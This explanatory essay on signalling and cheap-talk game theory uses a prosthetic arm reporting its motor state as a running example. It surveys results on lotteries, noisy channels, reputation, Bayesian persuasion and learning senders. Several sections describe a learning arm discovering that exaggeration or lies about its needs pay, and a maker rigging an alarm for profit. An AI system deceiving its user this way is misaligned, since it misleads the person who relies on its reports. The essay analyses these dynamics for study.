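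A healthy chick that begged would gain 0.3 and lose 0.4 (its loss from begging plus half of the parent's loss from feeding it), so it keeps quiet. A needy chick gains 0.8 and loses the same 0.4, so it begs. The parent does best by feeding only a chick that begs, because the parent loses 0.2 by feeding a chick, which is less than half of a needy chick's gain but more than half of a healthy chick's.

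Yet honest begging may leave both parent and chick worse off than if chicks couldn't beg. If half of chicks are needy, a parent who can't tell them apart should feed every chick. Counting relatives, the parent then averages 1.30 and the chick 1.40. With honest begging the averages fall to 1.25 and 1.15, and neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann made this objection to costly signalling in the 1990s, and asked how evolution would have moved animals from the better arrangement to the worse one. Researchers who measured the cost of begging also found it far too low to keep chicks honest. Bergstrom and Lachmann suggested that common interest keeps them honest instead. If a healthy chick gained less than 0.1 from food, half of what the parent loses by feeding it, it would have no reason to beg even if begging were free.

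### A conversation with a lottery in it

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, found that face-to-face talk followed by a written report from the expert can leave both sides better off. The receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model has no private information to share, but by speaking it helps make the outcome of the meeting unpredictable.

Wolitzky works through a case with a bias of 0.1. In that case, the best single-message code for the arm that reports how long it needs to rest has one cut, at 0.3. The conversation goes as follows.

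1. The arm reports whether the rest it needs is below or above 0.2.
2. If the report is "above", a lottery decides whether the talk continues. It does so with probability 5/9.
3. If the talk continues, the arm reports whether the rest it needs is below or above 0.4.

The arm and the person can run the lottery without trusting each other. Each picks a whole number from 0 to 8 at the same moment. They add the two numbers, divide by nine, and continue if the remainder is 4 or less. If either picks at random, all nine remainders are equally likely, so the other can't shift the odds.

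The person chooses a rest of 0.1 after "below". After "above", the person chooses 0.3 or 0.7 if the talk continues and 0.6 if it stops. An arm that needs 0.2 does best with a rest of 0.3. Reporting "below" gives it 0.1, a loss of 0.04. Reporting "above" gives it 0.3 five times in nine and 0.6, a loss of 0.09, four times in nine, so its average loss is also 0.04. If the second report were guaranteed, this arm and those that need slightly less would always report "above", but the risk of a much too long rest keeps their reports truthful.

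The person's expected loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and the arm's falls by the same amount, which is a very small gain for a fairly elaborate procedure. According to Wolitzky, conversations of this form improve on the single message for biases below 1/8, and a different construction does so between 1/8 and about 0.354. The exceptions are isolated values such as 1/8, 1/18 and 1/32, where adding talk can't improve on the best single-message code. In principle, the benefit matters more at higher biases, because a single message conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25, while conversation makes communication possible up to about 0.354.

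*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed. But the procedure is hard to follow, because when the lottery ends the talk, both parties would do better on average if the arm made its second report anyway. If they were known to reopen the conversation, the first report would no longer carry the risk that made it honest. Software can enforce the rule against reopening more easily than two people can.

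People also go back and forth with machines because the director usually knows things that the assistant doesn't, starting with the director's own goal. The model leaves out this simpler reason.

### Messages that sometimes get lost

An unreliable channel can have the same effect as the lottery. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) trace the idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which the sender owns a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two states, so the receiver learns the state if the pigeon arrives, but otherwise can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Both parties do better than they could with reliable messages, which would convey nothing.

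The same thing works for the rest-length example with a bias of 0.1. Suppose one message in 126 gets lost. The arm stays silent if it needs less than 0.04, sends "medium" if it needs between 0.04 and 0.32, and sends "long" above that. The person responds to "medium" with 0.18 and to "long" with 0.66, the midpoints of those ranges. Silence usually means that the arm needs almost no rest, but about 16% of silences are lost messages, so the person responds with 0.1 instead of 0.02, the midpoint of the silent range.

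This upward correction makes the code possible. Without noise, no equilibrium has three distinct messages when the bias is 0.1, because an arm with a very low need would exaggerate to avoid a rest of almost nothing. With noise, silence gets it a rest of 0.1, the ideal for an arm with no need. An arm at the cut of 0.04 has an ideal rest of 0.14, halfway between 0.1 and 0.18.

Blume and colleagues separate the effect on the person's expected loss into three parts. The finer code reduces the loss by 0.0028, lost information adds 0.0004, and the person's uncertainty about whether a silence is genuine adds 0.0015. The resulting loss is 0.0300, the same as with the lottery. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that even a trusted go-between who passes on recommendations can't do better than this. The lowest achievable loss is b(1 − b)/3 for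 any bias b below 1/2, and the right amount of noise always achieves it. The table follows from the formulas of Blume and colleagues.

| Bias b | Person's loss, reliable messages | Person's loss, best noise | Messages lost | Each side's gain from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.1% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.8% | 0.0008 |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 6.3% | 0.0075 |
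| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 13.5% | 0.0133 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 19.6% | 0.0033 |

At a bias of 0.3, reliable messages are useless, but losing about one in seven makes them useful. For biases from 1/4 up to 1/2, any amount of noise short of losing every message allows some communication. Below 1/4, too much noise does harm. Unlike Krishna and Morgan's lottery, noise can help even a sender that doesn't mind risk. Goltsman and colleagues also showed that, for biases between 1/8 and 1/2, a lottery between the two parties does worse than the best go-between in conversations of any finite length. Once the bias exceeds 1/2, nothing of this kind helps.

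These results don't justify building an unreliable radio link. If the arm's objective exactly matches the person's, lost messages only make the outcome worse. The benefit of noise also disappears if the arm can check that a message arrived and resend it, as engineers normally arrange. Reducing the conflict of interest works much better than adding noise. Halving the bias from 0.3 to 0.15 would reduce the person's loss to 0.0433 with reliable messages, a gain three times as large as the best noise can provide.

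### Credibility as something to spend

A sender that will meet the same receiver again has an extra reason to be truthful. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a receiver who is unsure of the sender's motives and can judge them only by what the sender does. The sender becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, which can sustain a long-term arrangement without a binding contract. The paper also identifies situations in which the sender benefits from exploiting the receiver's trust.

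A repeated version of Farrell and Rabin's hiring example shows what the sender has to weigh. Suppose an agency replaces Sally. It sends the employer a new candidate each month and earns what Sally would have earned. Half of the candidates have high ability. The employer learns the candidate's true ability after each placement and permanently ignores the agency after a lie.

With the same rewards as before, a lie about a low-ability candidate gains the agency 1 at once. It then loses an average of 1 on every future placement, because the employer offers everyone the undemanding job. If the relationship continues after each month with probability δ, the expected number of future placements is δ/(1 − δ), and honesty pays when

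δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

or when δ is at least one half. Both sides then gain from talk that would have collapsed in a single exchange.

The agency's honesty can end if both sides know which placement will be the last. In that placement the agency has no future trust to protect, so it would lie, and the employer, expecting this, wouldn't listen. Honesty in the placement before it would then earn the agency no future benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier placement, back to the first. Uncertainty about the agency's motives, as in Sobel's model, can prevent this. If the employer thinks the agency might be honest by nature, even a selfish agency gains by behaving as an honest one would, at least for a while.

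The other change is a rise in the stakes. With δ at 0.8, the agency expects four more placements and has 4 to lose. It stays truthful about ordinary candidates, but it will lie about an unusually important one if the lie would bring in 5.

A clean record can therefore be weak evidence for the receiver. Suppose the employer is 80% sure that the agency is honest by nature, and thinks a selfish one would lie about half of its weak candidates. After one truthful report about a weak candidate, Bayes' rule raises the 80% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 89%. But if a selfish agency would also tell the truth about ordinary candidates and wait to lie about an important one, truthful reports about ordinary candidates leave the figure at 80%, however many there are.

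Honest mistakes complicate this further. If an honest agency wrongly recommends one weak candidate in ten, a single bad recommendation lowers the employer's confidence that the agency is honest from 80% to 44%. An employer who then dropped the agency would often be dropping an honest one. A person wearing an arm with an imperfect sensor has the same problem.

A learning arm gives the future only as much weight as its designers set. In the agency's position, an arm that gave the next exchange less than half the weight of the current one would lie at the first opportunity, even if the person intended to wear it for ten years.

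### A sender that can bind itself

Reputation protects honesty by making a lie reduce the sender's later rewards, while commitment removes the option to lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, analysed a sender that picks a rule for producing signals before it knows the state, shows the rule to the receiver, and then can't distort or conceal the result.

In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full outcome.

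With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants.

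The judge convicts 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people, and acquits the other 40, who are innocent. She is right 70% of the time, the same as when she acquitted everyone, so she gains nothing from the investigation even though she understands it perfectly, knows why the prosecutor designed it that way and follows its results every time.

This is a serious problem for the claim that lasting signals benefit both parties. A receiver that gains nothing from a signal has no reason to prefer ignoring it to following it, so it may do either. A person's continued use of a signal therefore doesn't show that the signal helps them. The maker of an arm could copy the prosecutor by fixing in software how readily the overheating alarm sounds. If the motors overheat on 30 occasions in 100 and the maker profits from every rest, the most profitable alarm sounds on those 30 occasions and on 30 others.

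The result depends on the judge breaking ties in the prosecutor's favour and hearing the evidence at no cost. If hearing the evidence in 100 cases cost her as much as one wrong verdict, the prosecutor would have to limit himself to 29 convictions of innocent defendants, and she would then only break even by listening.

Without commitment, the prosecutor would call everyone guilty and the judge would ignore him. In the example of the arm with two grip settings, where some communication is possible even without commitment, commitment would raise the arm's average reward from 1 to 1.67 and leave the person's at 0.11. Commitment also makes the sender's problem easier to solve. A computer can quickly find the best rule to commit to by solving a linear programme, whereas Babichenko and colleagues proved that even approximating the sender's best cheap-talk equilibrium is NP-hard.

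A sender can gain the same power by controlling what it learns. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcomes are identical if the sender publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides how much to reveal through verifiable messages. A maker that fits a crude temperature sensor may be doing much the same thing as one that programs an alarm to go off too easily.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies commitment that sometimes fails. In it, a central bank becomes less persuasive because a firm can no longer take its reports at face value. The same happens to the prosecutor if he can secretly rewrite some of the findings, since he would always write "guilty". If he can do this in a third of cases and keeps his original investigation, "guilty" will cover 30 guilty people and about 43 innocent ones, and the judge will acquit everyone. He can restore the 60% conviction rate by commissioning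 a better investigation, which wrongly incriminates only 10 of the 70 innocent defendants. But if he can rewrite more than three findings in seven, no investigation will persuade the judge to convict, and the conviction rate drops straight from 60% to zero.

### A receiver that can bind itself

The judge does badly because she convicts on the weakest evidence that makes conviction worthwhile. If she could commit to a higher standard, the prosecutor would have to supply better evidence to get any convictions.

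| Certainty the judge requires | Innocent people convicted, per 100 defendants | All convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 60% | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 75% | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 100 |

The prosecutor still prefers 30 convictions to none, so both sides gain in every row except the first. The standard is hard to keep, however, because a judge who had promised to require 75% would be tempted to convict on evidence that makes guilt 60% likely. In laboratory versions of such games, Frechette (2017) found that senders gave more information to more demanding receivers, but less than the theory predicts when receivers couldn't verify their messages.

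The same logic explains Kamenica and Gentzkow's result that closer interests can reduce communication when the sender can commit, whereas in cheap talk they allow more. Suppose the judge minded wrongful convictions less and would convict at 40% certainty. The judge's interests would be closer to the prosecutor's, but the prosecutor would choose a vaguer investigation that incriminated 45 of the 70 innocent defendants.

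A receiver can also commit by handing over the decision. Goltsman and colleagues proved that, in the rest-length example, the best binding rule for the person is to let the arm choose any rest up to a ceiling of 1 − b. With a bias b of 0.1, the ceiling is 54 minutes. The person's expected loss is then 0.0087, compared with 0.0300 under the best possible talk, and the arm's is 0.0027, compared with 0.0400. The arm usually takes six minutes more rest than is best for the person, but the person loses much less from this than from the vague messages the arm sends when it has to persuade.

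But the person must not override the arm's choice. If the arm takes a 27-minute rest, the person can infer that its motors need only 21 minutes. If the person then shortened the rest, the arm would have a reason to request more time in future.

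## What has been proved about learning to signal by trial and error

The codes in the last two sections work only if each party knows how the other behaves. The owner of a new arm doesn't yet know what its tones mean, and the arm has no record of how its owner responds. Pilarski and colleagues advise the sender to vary its signals until it finds ones that help both sides. Mathematicians have proved where this leads for a few simple kinds of learner. The outcome depends heavily on the number of states, whether the two parties have the same interests, and how quickly the receiver adapts.

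### Learning by adding balls to urns

The simplest learner picks each option with a probability proportional to the total reward that option has brought so far. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that such players need to observe only their own rewards, and may not know that they are playing a game with anyone.

The rule is easy to follow if we picture it as drawing marked balls from urns. Take the arm whose motors are hot half the time and cool half the time, where both parties get the same reward. The arm has one urn for each state, hot or cool, and each urn starts with a "tone 1" ball and a "tone 2" ball. The person has one urn for each tone, and each starts with a "rest" ball and a "carry on" ball. A round goes as follows.

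1. The arm draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sounds that tone.
2. The person draws a ball from the urn for that tone and takes the action marked on it.
3. Both put their balls back. If the action was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from. If it was wrong, the urns stay as they were.

The table shows one possible run of five rounds. In each pair, the first number is the count of "tone 1" or "rest" balls, and the second is the count of "tone 2" or "carry on" balls.

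| Round | Hot urn | Cool urn | Tone 1 urn | Tone 2 urn | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.500 |
| 1: hot, tone 1, rest | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.514 |
| 2: cool, tone 1, rest | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.514 |
| 3: cool, tone 2, carry on | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.556 |
| 4: hot, tone 1, rest | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.587 |
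| 5: hot, tone 2, rest | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 0.533 |

The success in round 1 raises the chance of success to 61% when the motors are hot but lowers it to 42% when they are cool, because the person is now more likely to choose resting after tone 1. Round 3 starts to correct this by giving the cool state its own tone. Round 5 succeeds by luck, against the emerging code. Both parties reinforce it because they cannot tell luck from a good code, and success in the next round becomes less likely.

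### Two equally likely states

In 2009, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that, despite these setbacks, with probability 1 the share of successful rounds tends to 100% and the pair ends up using one of the two perfect codes. Each code is equally likely if the urns start with one ball of each kind.

The proof rests on a useful fact about the chance of success. Let h₁ and h₂ be the numbers of tone 1 and tone 2 balls in the hot urn, and c₁ and c₂ the numbers in the cool urn. The person's urns mirror the arm's, because the two always add balls together, so these four numbers describe everything. The chance of success in the next round is

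1/2 + (h₁c₂ − h₂c₁)² / [2(h₁ + h₂)(c₁ + c₂)(h₁ + c₁)(h₂ + c₂)]

It is never below one half, which is what the pair would get by guessing. It equals one half only in the babbling case, h₁c₂ = h₂c₁, where the hot and cool urns contain the same mix of tones and the person learns nothing from a tone.

Argiento and colleagues showed that, once the two mixes differ, the difference tends to grow. The pair must therefore end either at a perfect code or back at babbling. They ruled out babbling by showing that random draws keep pushing the pair away from it, and the drift then carries the pair further. The hardest case was when a state or a tone accounts for a vanishing share of all the balls, because random draws then have little effect.

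The pair reaches a perfect code from any starting numbers of balls above zero, even unequal ones, but one code may be more likely than the other. A designer who wants a high tone to mean hot can therefore put extra balls in the right urns before the owner first wears the arm, which makes that code more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Learning can still be slow, because neither party ever removes a ball. If each urn holds 500 balls that fit the code and 10 that don't, almost 4% of rounds fail.

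The theorem also requires the two states to be equally common. Suppose the motors are cool nine times in ten, and that after some early rounds each of the person's urns holds nine "carry on" balls and one "rest" ball. The person is right in 90% of cool rounds and 10% of hot ones, so they add a "carry on" ball in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rounds and a "rest" ball in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The new balls favour "carry on" by 81 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 in the urns, so the person rests less and less often. If the states were equally common, the person would add new balls at the same 9 to 1 ratio as in the urns, which would leave time for a difference between the tones to develop.

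Argiento and colleagues found in simulations that when one state is more common than the other, the receiver can end up ignoring the signal and always taking the action that suits the more common state. Huttegger and colleagues report that this also provably happens from many starting points in a related model, in which large populations evolve instead of individuals learning. This matters for warnings because they usually concern something rare.

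### More states and codes that stop improving

Argiento and colleagues simulated pairs learning with three states, three signals and three actions. Some pairs reached a perfect code, and others appeared to settle on a flawed one. Urn learning slows down so much that the researchers couldn't tell whether the second group had stopped changing, and they left the question open.

Hu and colleagues answered it two years later with the proof, mentioned earlier, that a pair's expected reward rises on average but the pair can still settle permanently on a flawed code. The codes that can last can be described using a diagram with a line between each state and each signal that the sender keeps using for it. The lines connect the states and signals into separate groups. Hu and colleagues proved that learning can end at any code in which every state and signal has at least one line and every group contains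 only one state or only one signal. A state may have several signals (synonyms), or a signal may cover several states (a bottleneck), but a state with several signals can't share any of them with another state.

The average reward in such a code is the number of groups divided by the number of states. Huttegger and colleagues illustrate a code with four states and four signals, in which one state has two signals and one signal covers two states. It has three groups, so its average reward is 75% of the maximum. In the worst case with ten states and ten signals, one state has nine signals and the tenth signal covers the other nine states. That makes two groups and an average reward of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for babbling. The theorem proves only that this outcome has a probability above zero, which may be tiny.

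Such a code lasts because both parties must make an unlikely choice in the same round to repair it. Suppose signal 1 stands for states 1 and 2, while signals 2 and 3 both stand for state 3. The obvious repair is to use signal 3 for state 2. But if the arm tries this, the person almost certainly draws action 3, the round fails, and neither party learns anything from it. If one ball in a hundred favours the repair in each of the two urns, the repair succeeds in one out of every 10,000 rounds in which state 2 occurs. As the urns fill, the chance per round falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of rounds, so the repair may succeed only a few times, however long the pair continues.

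A sender that follows the advice to vary its signals can therefore stop improving well short of the best code, even when its partner has exactly the same goal. Someone who can change both the sender and its partner at once, like the clinic staff Pilarski and colleagues describe, could easily fix the code.

A different learning rule may also avoid the problem. Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, attributes it to the sender consulting only the urn for the current state. If the sender already uses signal 1 for state 1 almost every time, it has a good reason not to use signal 1 for state 2, but it ignores this. Other researchers have tried to fix the problem by making learners forget old rewards or remove balls after a failure, but whether this works often depends on the settings.

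Shearer instead gives the sender one urn for each signal, filled with balls marked with states. The sender goes through the signals in a fixed order, draws a ball from each urn, and sends the first signal whose ball matches the current state. If none matches, it stays silent. Once the urn for signal 1 is full of "state 1" balls, the sender will nearly always pass over signal 1 when the state is 2. The receiver goes through its possible actions in the same way.

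Shearer proved that if learning under this rule settles, it settles on a perfect code, even when some states are more common than others. The full proof is for two states, and Shearer says that the same steps work for any number. Shearer also says that learning always settles, but the proofs assume this, so the evidence for it comes from simulations. In one set of 10,000 runs with five states, the rarest of which came up 1.3% of the time, 99.1% of the runs had a success rate above 99.9% after ten million rounds. The failures of urn learning therefore seem to come from its particular rule, not from trial and error in general. However, ten million rounds is far more than one person will ever have with an arm.

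### A learning sender and a receiver that keeps up

The urn theorems assume that both parties learn equally slowly and always receive the same reward. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) changes both assumptions. The sender uses Q-learning, a standard method in machine learning, and the receiver always makes the best response to the sender's current behaviour. The paper's example is a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts, but the model is a version of Crawford and Sobel's, so it also fits the arm that reports how long its motors need to rest. Suppose the possible rests are 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 60 minutes, giving 21 equally likely states, and the arm has 21 messages.

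The arm keeps a table with one entry, Q(θ, m), for every pair of state and message, or 441 entries in all. Each entry estimates the reward from sending message m in state θ. After each round, the arm updates only the entry it has just used:

new Q(θ, m) = (1 − α) × old Q(θ, m) + α × reward

The reward is minus the squared difference, in hours, between the rest the person chooses and the arm's ideal, plus random noise. The learning rate α was 0.05 in the simulations. If the old estimate is −0.04 and the reward is −0.01, the new estimate is 0.95 × (−0.04) + 0.05 × (−0.01) = −0.0385. Old rewards therefore lose influence with each update, whereas in an urn they are never discounted. Q-learning normally includes a term for future rewards, but Calvano and colleagues set it to zero in their main model because the current message doesn't affect which state comes next.

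The arm doesn't always send the message with the highest estimate. It chooses each message with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(θ, m)/τ)

where τ, the temperature, controls how much it explores. If two estimates differ by 0.01, the arm picks the better message 1.01 times as often as the other when τ is 1, 2.7 times as often when τ is 0.01, and about 22,000 times as often when τ is 0.001. The temperature falls over time to a small positive value. In addition, the arm picks a message completely at random in a small share ε of rounds, which was one in a thousand in the simulations.

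The person knows all these probabilities but can't tell whether a particular message was random. They choose the average of the states that might have produced the message, weighted by how likely each is.

Calvano and colleagues proved that if this process settles, it settles very close to an equilibrium, provided the final amount of exploration is small enough. The process can't reach every equilibrium, because the arm gives equally good messages equal probabilities and so can't maintain an equilibrium that requires an uneven mixture of them. This rules out the equilibrium in which an arm with two grip settings had to lie exactly a third of the time in one state.

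### Why babbling unravels

Suppose first that the arm and the person have the same ideal rest, so the bias b is zero. Babbling is an equilibrium here too, with the arm sending all 21 messages equally often in every state and the person always choosing 30 minutes.

A small accident is enough to end it. If the arm happens to send message 5 twice as often as before when its motors need 12 minutes, the person infers that message 5 now slightly indicates a need for shorter rests and responds with about 29 minutes instead of 30. Because this suits the arm better when it needs a short rest and worse when it needs a long one, it sends message 5 more often when it needs a short rest and switches to other messages when it needs a long one. Message 5 then indicates short rests more clearly, so the person responds with an even shorter one, and the cycle repeats, strengthening the signal.

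Neither party has to plan the change or take a loss to start it. In the equilibrium analysis, babbling survived because the person ignored every message. Here the person reacts to the slightest connection between message and state, so the arm gets an immediate reward for creating one. A real person probably wouldn't notice a change that justified a one-minute difference in their response, so the move away from babbling would start much more slowly, if at all.

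### Which codes last

Full honesty would give both parties the highest reward, but learning can also settle on codes that fall slightly short of it. Calvano and colleagues proved that, when exploration ends at a low enough level, learning can settle on an equilibrium if and only if that equilibrium has three properties.

- **Connected messages.** If the arm uses a message in two states, it also uses it in every state between them. It can't use one message for both very short and very long rests and another for everything in between.
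- **A separate middle state.** The arm shares no message between the 30-minute state and any other. A message that the arm sends only at random tells the person nothing, so the person responds to it with 30 minutes. That is exactly right when the motors need 30 minutes, and the arm learns to use it then.
- **Neighbouring groups of similar size.** When the arm pools states under one message, the number of states in neighbouring groups differs by at most one.

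An example that breaks the last property illustrates it. In this example, one message covers rests of 0, 3, 6 and 9 minutes, and the next covers 12 and 15. The person responds with 4.5 and 13.5 minutes. Both responses are equally far from 9, so an arm that needs 9 minutes starts to send both messages equally often. This moves the responses to about 3.9 and 12.6 minutes. The second message is now clearly better for a 9-minute rest, so the arm sends only that one, which leaves three states in each group.

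These properties limit how bad the final code can be. Calvano and colleagues score a code by the share of the possible gain it achieves, so babbling scores 0 and full honesty scores 1. With 21 states, the worst code that can last gives the middle state its own message and, moving outwards on each side, puts the other states in groups of one, two, three and four. This code uses nine messages and scores 0.980. The lowest score a lasting code can have gets closer to 1 as the number of states grows, because the largest group grows only with the square root of that number.

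In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, the final scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.995, with a median of 0.986. When the runs started from full honesty, the scores ranged from 0.985 to 0.997, so even these learners always lost some of their initial precision.

This is a much better guarantee than the one for urn learners, who could in principle end up with 20% of the maximum reward in a ten-state game. This is partly because a person who rests the arm for 54 minutes instead of 57 loses very little here, whereas any wrong action in the urn model earns nothing, however close it is. The person in this model also adjusts at once, so adopting a better message doesn't require two unlikely choices to coincide.

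The runs also lasted up to 100 million rounds. An arm that sent a thousand messages a day would take about 270 years to send that many, but a platform that learns from millions of users could do it in a reasonable time.

### Exploration as a source of noise

An arm must try new messages to discover better ones, but each random message makes the others less believable, because the person can't tell which messages are random.

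Suppose the arm reports its state honestly in 80% of rounds and sends a random message in the other 20%. Random messages come from all states equally, and the average state is 30 minutes. When the arm reports 54 minutes, the person should therefore choose

0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 30 = 49.2 minutes

If an arm that needs 54 minutes of rest reports 54, the person chooses too short a rest. If it reports 60, the person chooses 54, which is best for both of them. The arm learns to exaggerate even though its interests are identical to the person's.

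The message "60 minutes" now covers several states, so the person responds to it with a shorter rest than before. The same thing happens at the other end of the range, where an arm that needs very little rest learns to report that it needs none. This is why the largest groups form at the two ends. With 21 states, exaggerating starts to increase an otherwise honest arm's reward once random messages make up more than about 5% of the total.

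By the end of the simulations, random messages were far rarer than that. But the arm had learned to pool states during the early rounds, when it was exploring a lot and the person had good reason to discount its reports. Many of the resulting codes remain stable after exploration has almost stopped, so the arm keeps using them.

### When interests differ, the code never settles

If the arm's ideal rest is six minutes longer than the person's, then b = 0.1. Calvano and colleagues proved that, with 21 states, learning cannot settle on any equilibrium once b exceeds 0.025, or a minute and a half. Learning can only settle close to an equilibrium, so the arm's messages here must keep changing for ever.

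Unused messages are one reason. In the two-message code described earlier for this bias, the person responds with 9 minutes to "short" and 39 to "long". An arm that needs 24 minutes does best with 30, but "long" gets it 39. In equilibrium, the person could treat any unfamiliar message as if it were "short" or "long". Exploration rules this out, because the arm now sends every unused message at random from time to time, and the person's correct response to such a message is 30 minutes. An arm that needs 24 minutes learns that sending an unused message gets it the ideal response, and the code starts to break down.

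The arm could use every message by treating the spare ones as synonyms, but synonyms are unstable for the same reason babbling is. Once one synonym becomes slightly more likely than the others to mean one of the longer rests in its group, the arm has a reason to use it differently.

In the simulations, one or more stable groups formed at the top of the range, and below them the code cycled in a way that Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator. With a bias of six minutes, the cycle works roughly as follows.

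1. The arm has a separate message for each of the lower states. When it needs 12 minutes it would like 18, so it learns to send the message for 18.
2. That message now covers both states, and the person responds to it with about 15 minutes.
3. An arm that really needs 18 minutes would like 24, so it moves up to the message for 24. The same happens further up the range.
4. The arm eventually stops using the message that once stood for the lowest state, except at random. The person's response to it drifts towards 30 minutes.
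5. An arm that needs about 24 minutes finds that this abandoned message gets it close to its ideal. It adopts the message, and so escapes from the lower states that had joined it.
6. The person learns the message's new meaning, the lower states start to copy it, and the cycle continues.

The person can still learn a lot from the messages at any one moment, because the arm sends different messages for most of the lower states and the person keeps up with the changes. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of ten million rounds each at biases of 0.1 and 0.2. On average, both the sender and the receiver did considerably better under the final policies than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

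This is possible because a sender in equilibrium has no better message available, while the learning arm nearly always has one it hasn't found yet. Its slowness to find that message benefits both sides, a little like the commitments in the last section. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a platform could do better by letting a learning algorithm make its recommendations than by calculating the best equilibrium and playing it.

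The result partly answers an objection from the hiring example, where a sender that kept whatever raised its own reward would discover a lie that benefited it and ruin a useful code. The arm in these simulations finds such lies constantly. Each one damages the message it exploits, but the person adjusts and other messages take over. The 21 messages leave plenty of room for this, whereas the job applicant had only two claims to choose between. The gain was found in simulations at two levels of bias. Calvano and colleagues proved only that the code never settles, which could be true even if both sides did badly.

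Huttegger and colleagues found something similar in a game played by an evolving population. The receiver wants to match a high or low state, and the sender always prefers the "high" action. When the state is high 40% of the time, the only equilibria are uninformative and give the sender 0.48 and the receiver 0.6. Honest signalling would give them 0.88 and 1, but a sender facing a trusting receiver could get 1 by always claiming "high". In a small population whose members copied successful strategies and only rarely tried new ones, perfect signalling prevailed 57% of the time and equilibrium play only 19%. Moving from no communication to honesty gained the sender 0.40, while moving from honesty to lying gained only another 0.12, so the population made the second move less readily. Larger populations spent less of their time signalling honestly.

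### How slowly to stop exploring

A designer has to choose how fast the temperature falls. If it starts at 1 and follows the schedule in the main simulations, it reaches its lowest value after about 92,000 rounds.

When interests were identical, Calvano and colleagues found that lowering the temperature very slowly nearly always led to full honesty. When interests differed, past a certain point, the slower the cooling, the worse the final cycle was for the sender. They don't spell out the mechanism, but a longer search probably finds more of the messages that raise the sender's reward. If the arm and the person have the same interests, the most rewarding messages are honest ones, and extra time helps the arm escape the groups it formed early on. If the arm's reward favours longer rests, the extra time also helps it find more ways to exaggerate, and the person's responses make those exaggerations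 worthless.

So a more thorough search isn't always better, even for the sender doing the searching. A designer who isn't sure whether the arm's reward matches the owner's interests may do better to cut exploration short. The drawback is that if the two do match, the code will be slightly worse than a fully honest one.

### What the person has to do

The person in this model is an unusually capable receiver, who knows the arm's current probabilities for every state and message and recalculates their response whenever these change. Calvano and colleagues showed that the results also hold for a receiver who has to learn, provided the receiver eventually learns much faster than the sender. That may be realistic for a platform that rarely updates its algorithm, but it is less so for someone wearing an arm that adjusts itself after every movement.

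The person's task can be easier if messages keep their natural meanings. The theorems don't determine which message stands for which state, so the arm might use "10 minutes" to mean 50. In further simulations, Calvano and colleagues either slightly reduced the sender's reward when it departed from a message's natural meaning or included some receivers who took every message at face value. The same patterns appeared, and messages kept their natural meanings.

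The person also chooses the best rest for the current round without considering how that choice will affect what the arm learns. This makes sense for one host among millions on a rental platform, but the owner of an arm is its only teacher and has good reason to reward clear signals and punish exaggeration. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a patient receiver could eventually impose the code it prefers, at least on a sender that gives some weight to future rewards.

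The learner treats each of its 441 entries separately, so nothing it learns about a 12-minute rest helps it with a 15-minute one. Modern systems use neural networks, which do apply what they learn about one state to similar states, but none of these theorems covers them.

Calvano and colleagues expect worse results if the receiver learns more slowly than the sender. The arm would then adapt to responses the person was already abandoning, and might overcorrect with more and more extreme messages. They suggest the cycles could grow or collapse into babbling, but haven't proved it.

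## Simulations in which both sides learn

The receiver modelled by Calvano and colleagues always knows how the sender currently behaves. The owner of a new arm has to learn this from experience, while the arm is still learning how its owner responds. Condorelli and Furlan (2024) simulated this harder case in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*. They gave the sender and the receiver the same simple learning rule and had them play Crawford and Sobel's game.

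### Two tables of estimates

When the simulation is applied to the arm that reports how long its motors need to rest, the rest needed is 0, 12, 24, 36, 48 or 60 minutes, all equally likely. The arm has six messages, which have no meaning at the start. The person chooses a rest of any multiple of 6 minutes from 0 to 60. The arm and the person both have squared losses, as before, and the arm's ideal rest exceeds the person's by the bias b.

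The arm keeps a table of 36 estimates, one for each pair of state and message. The person keeps 66, one for each pair of message and rest.

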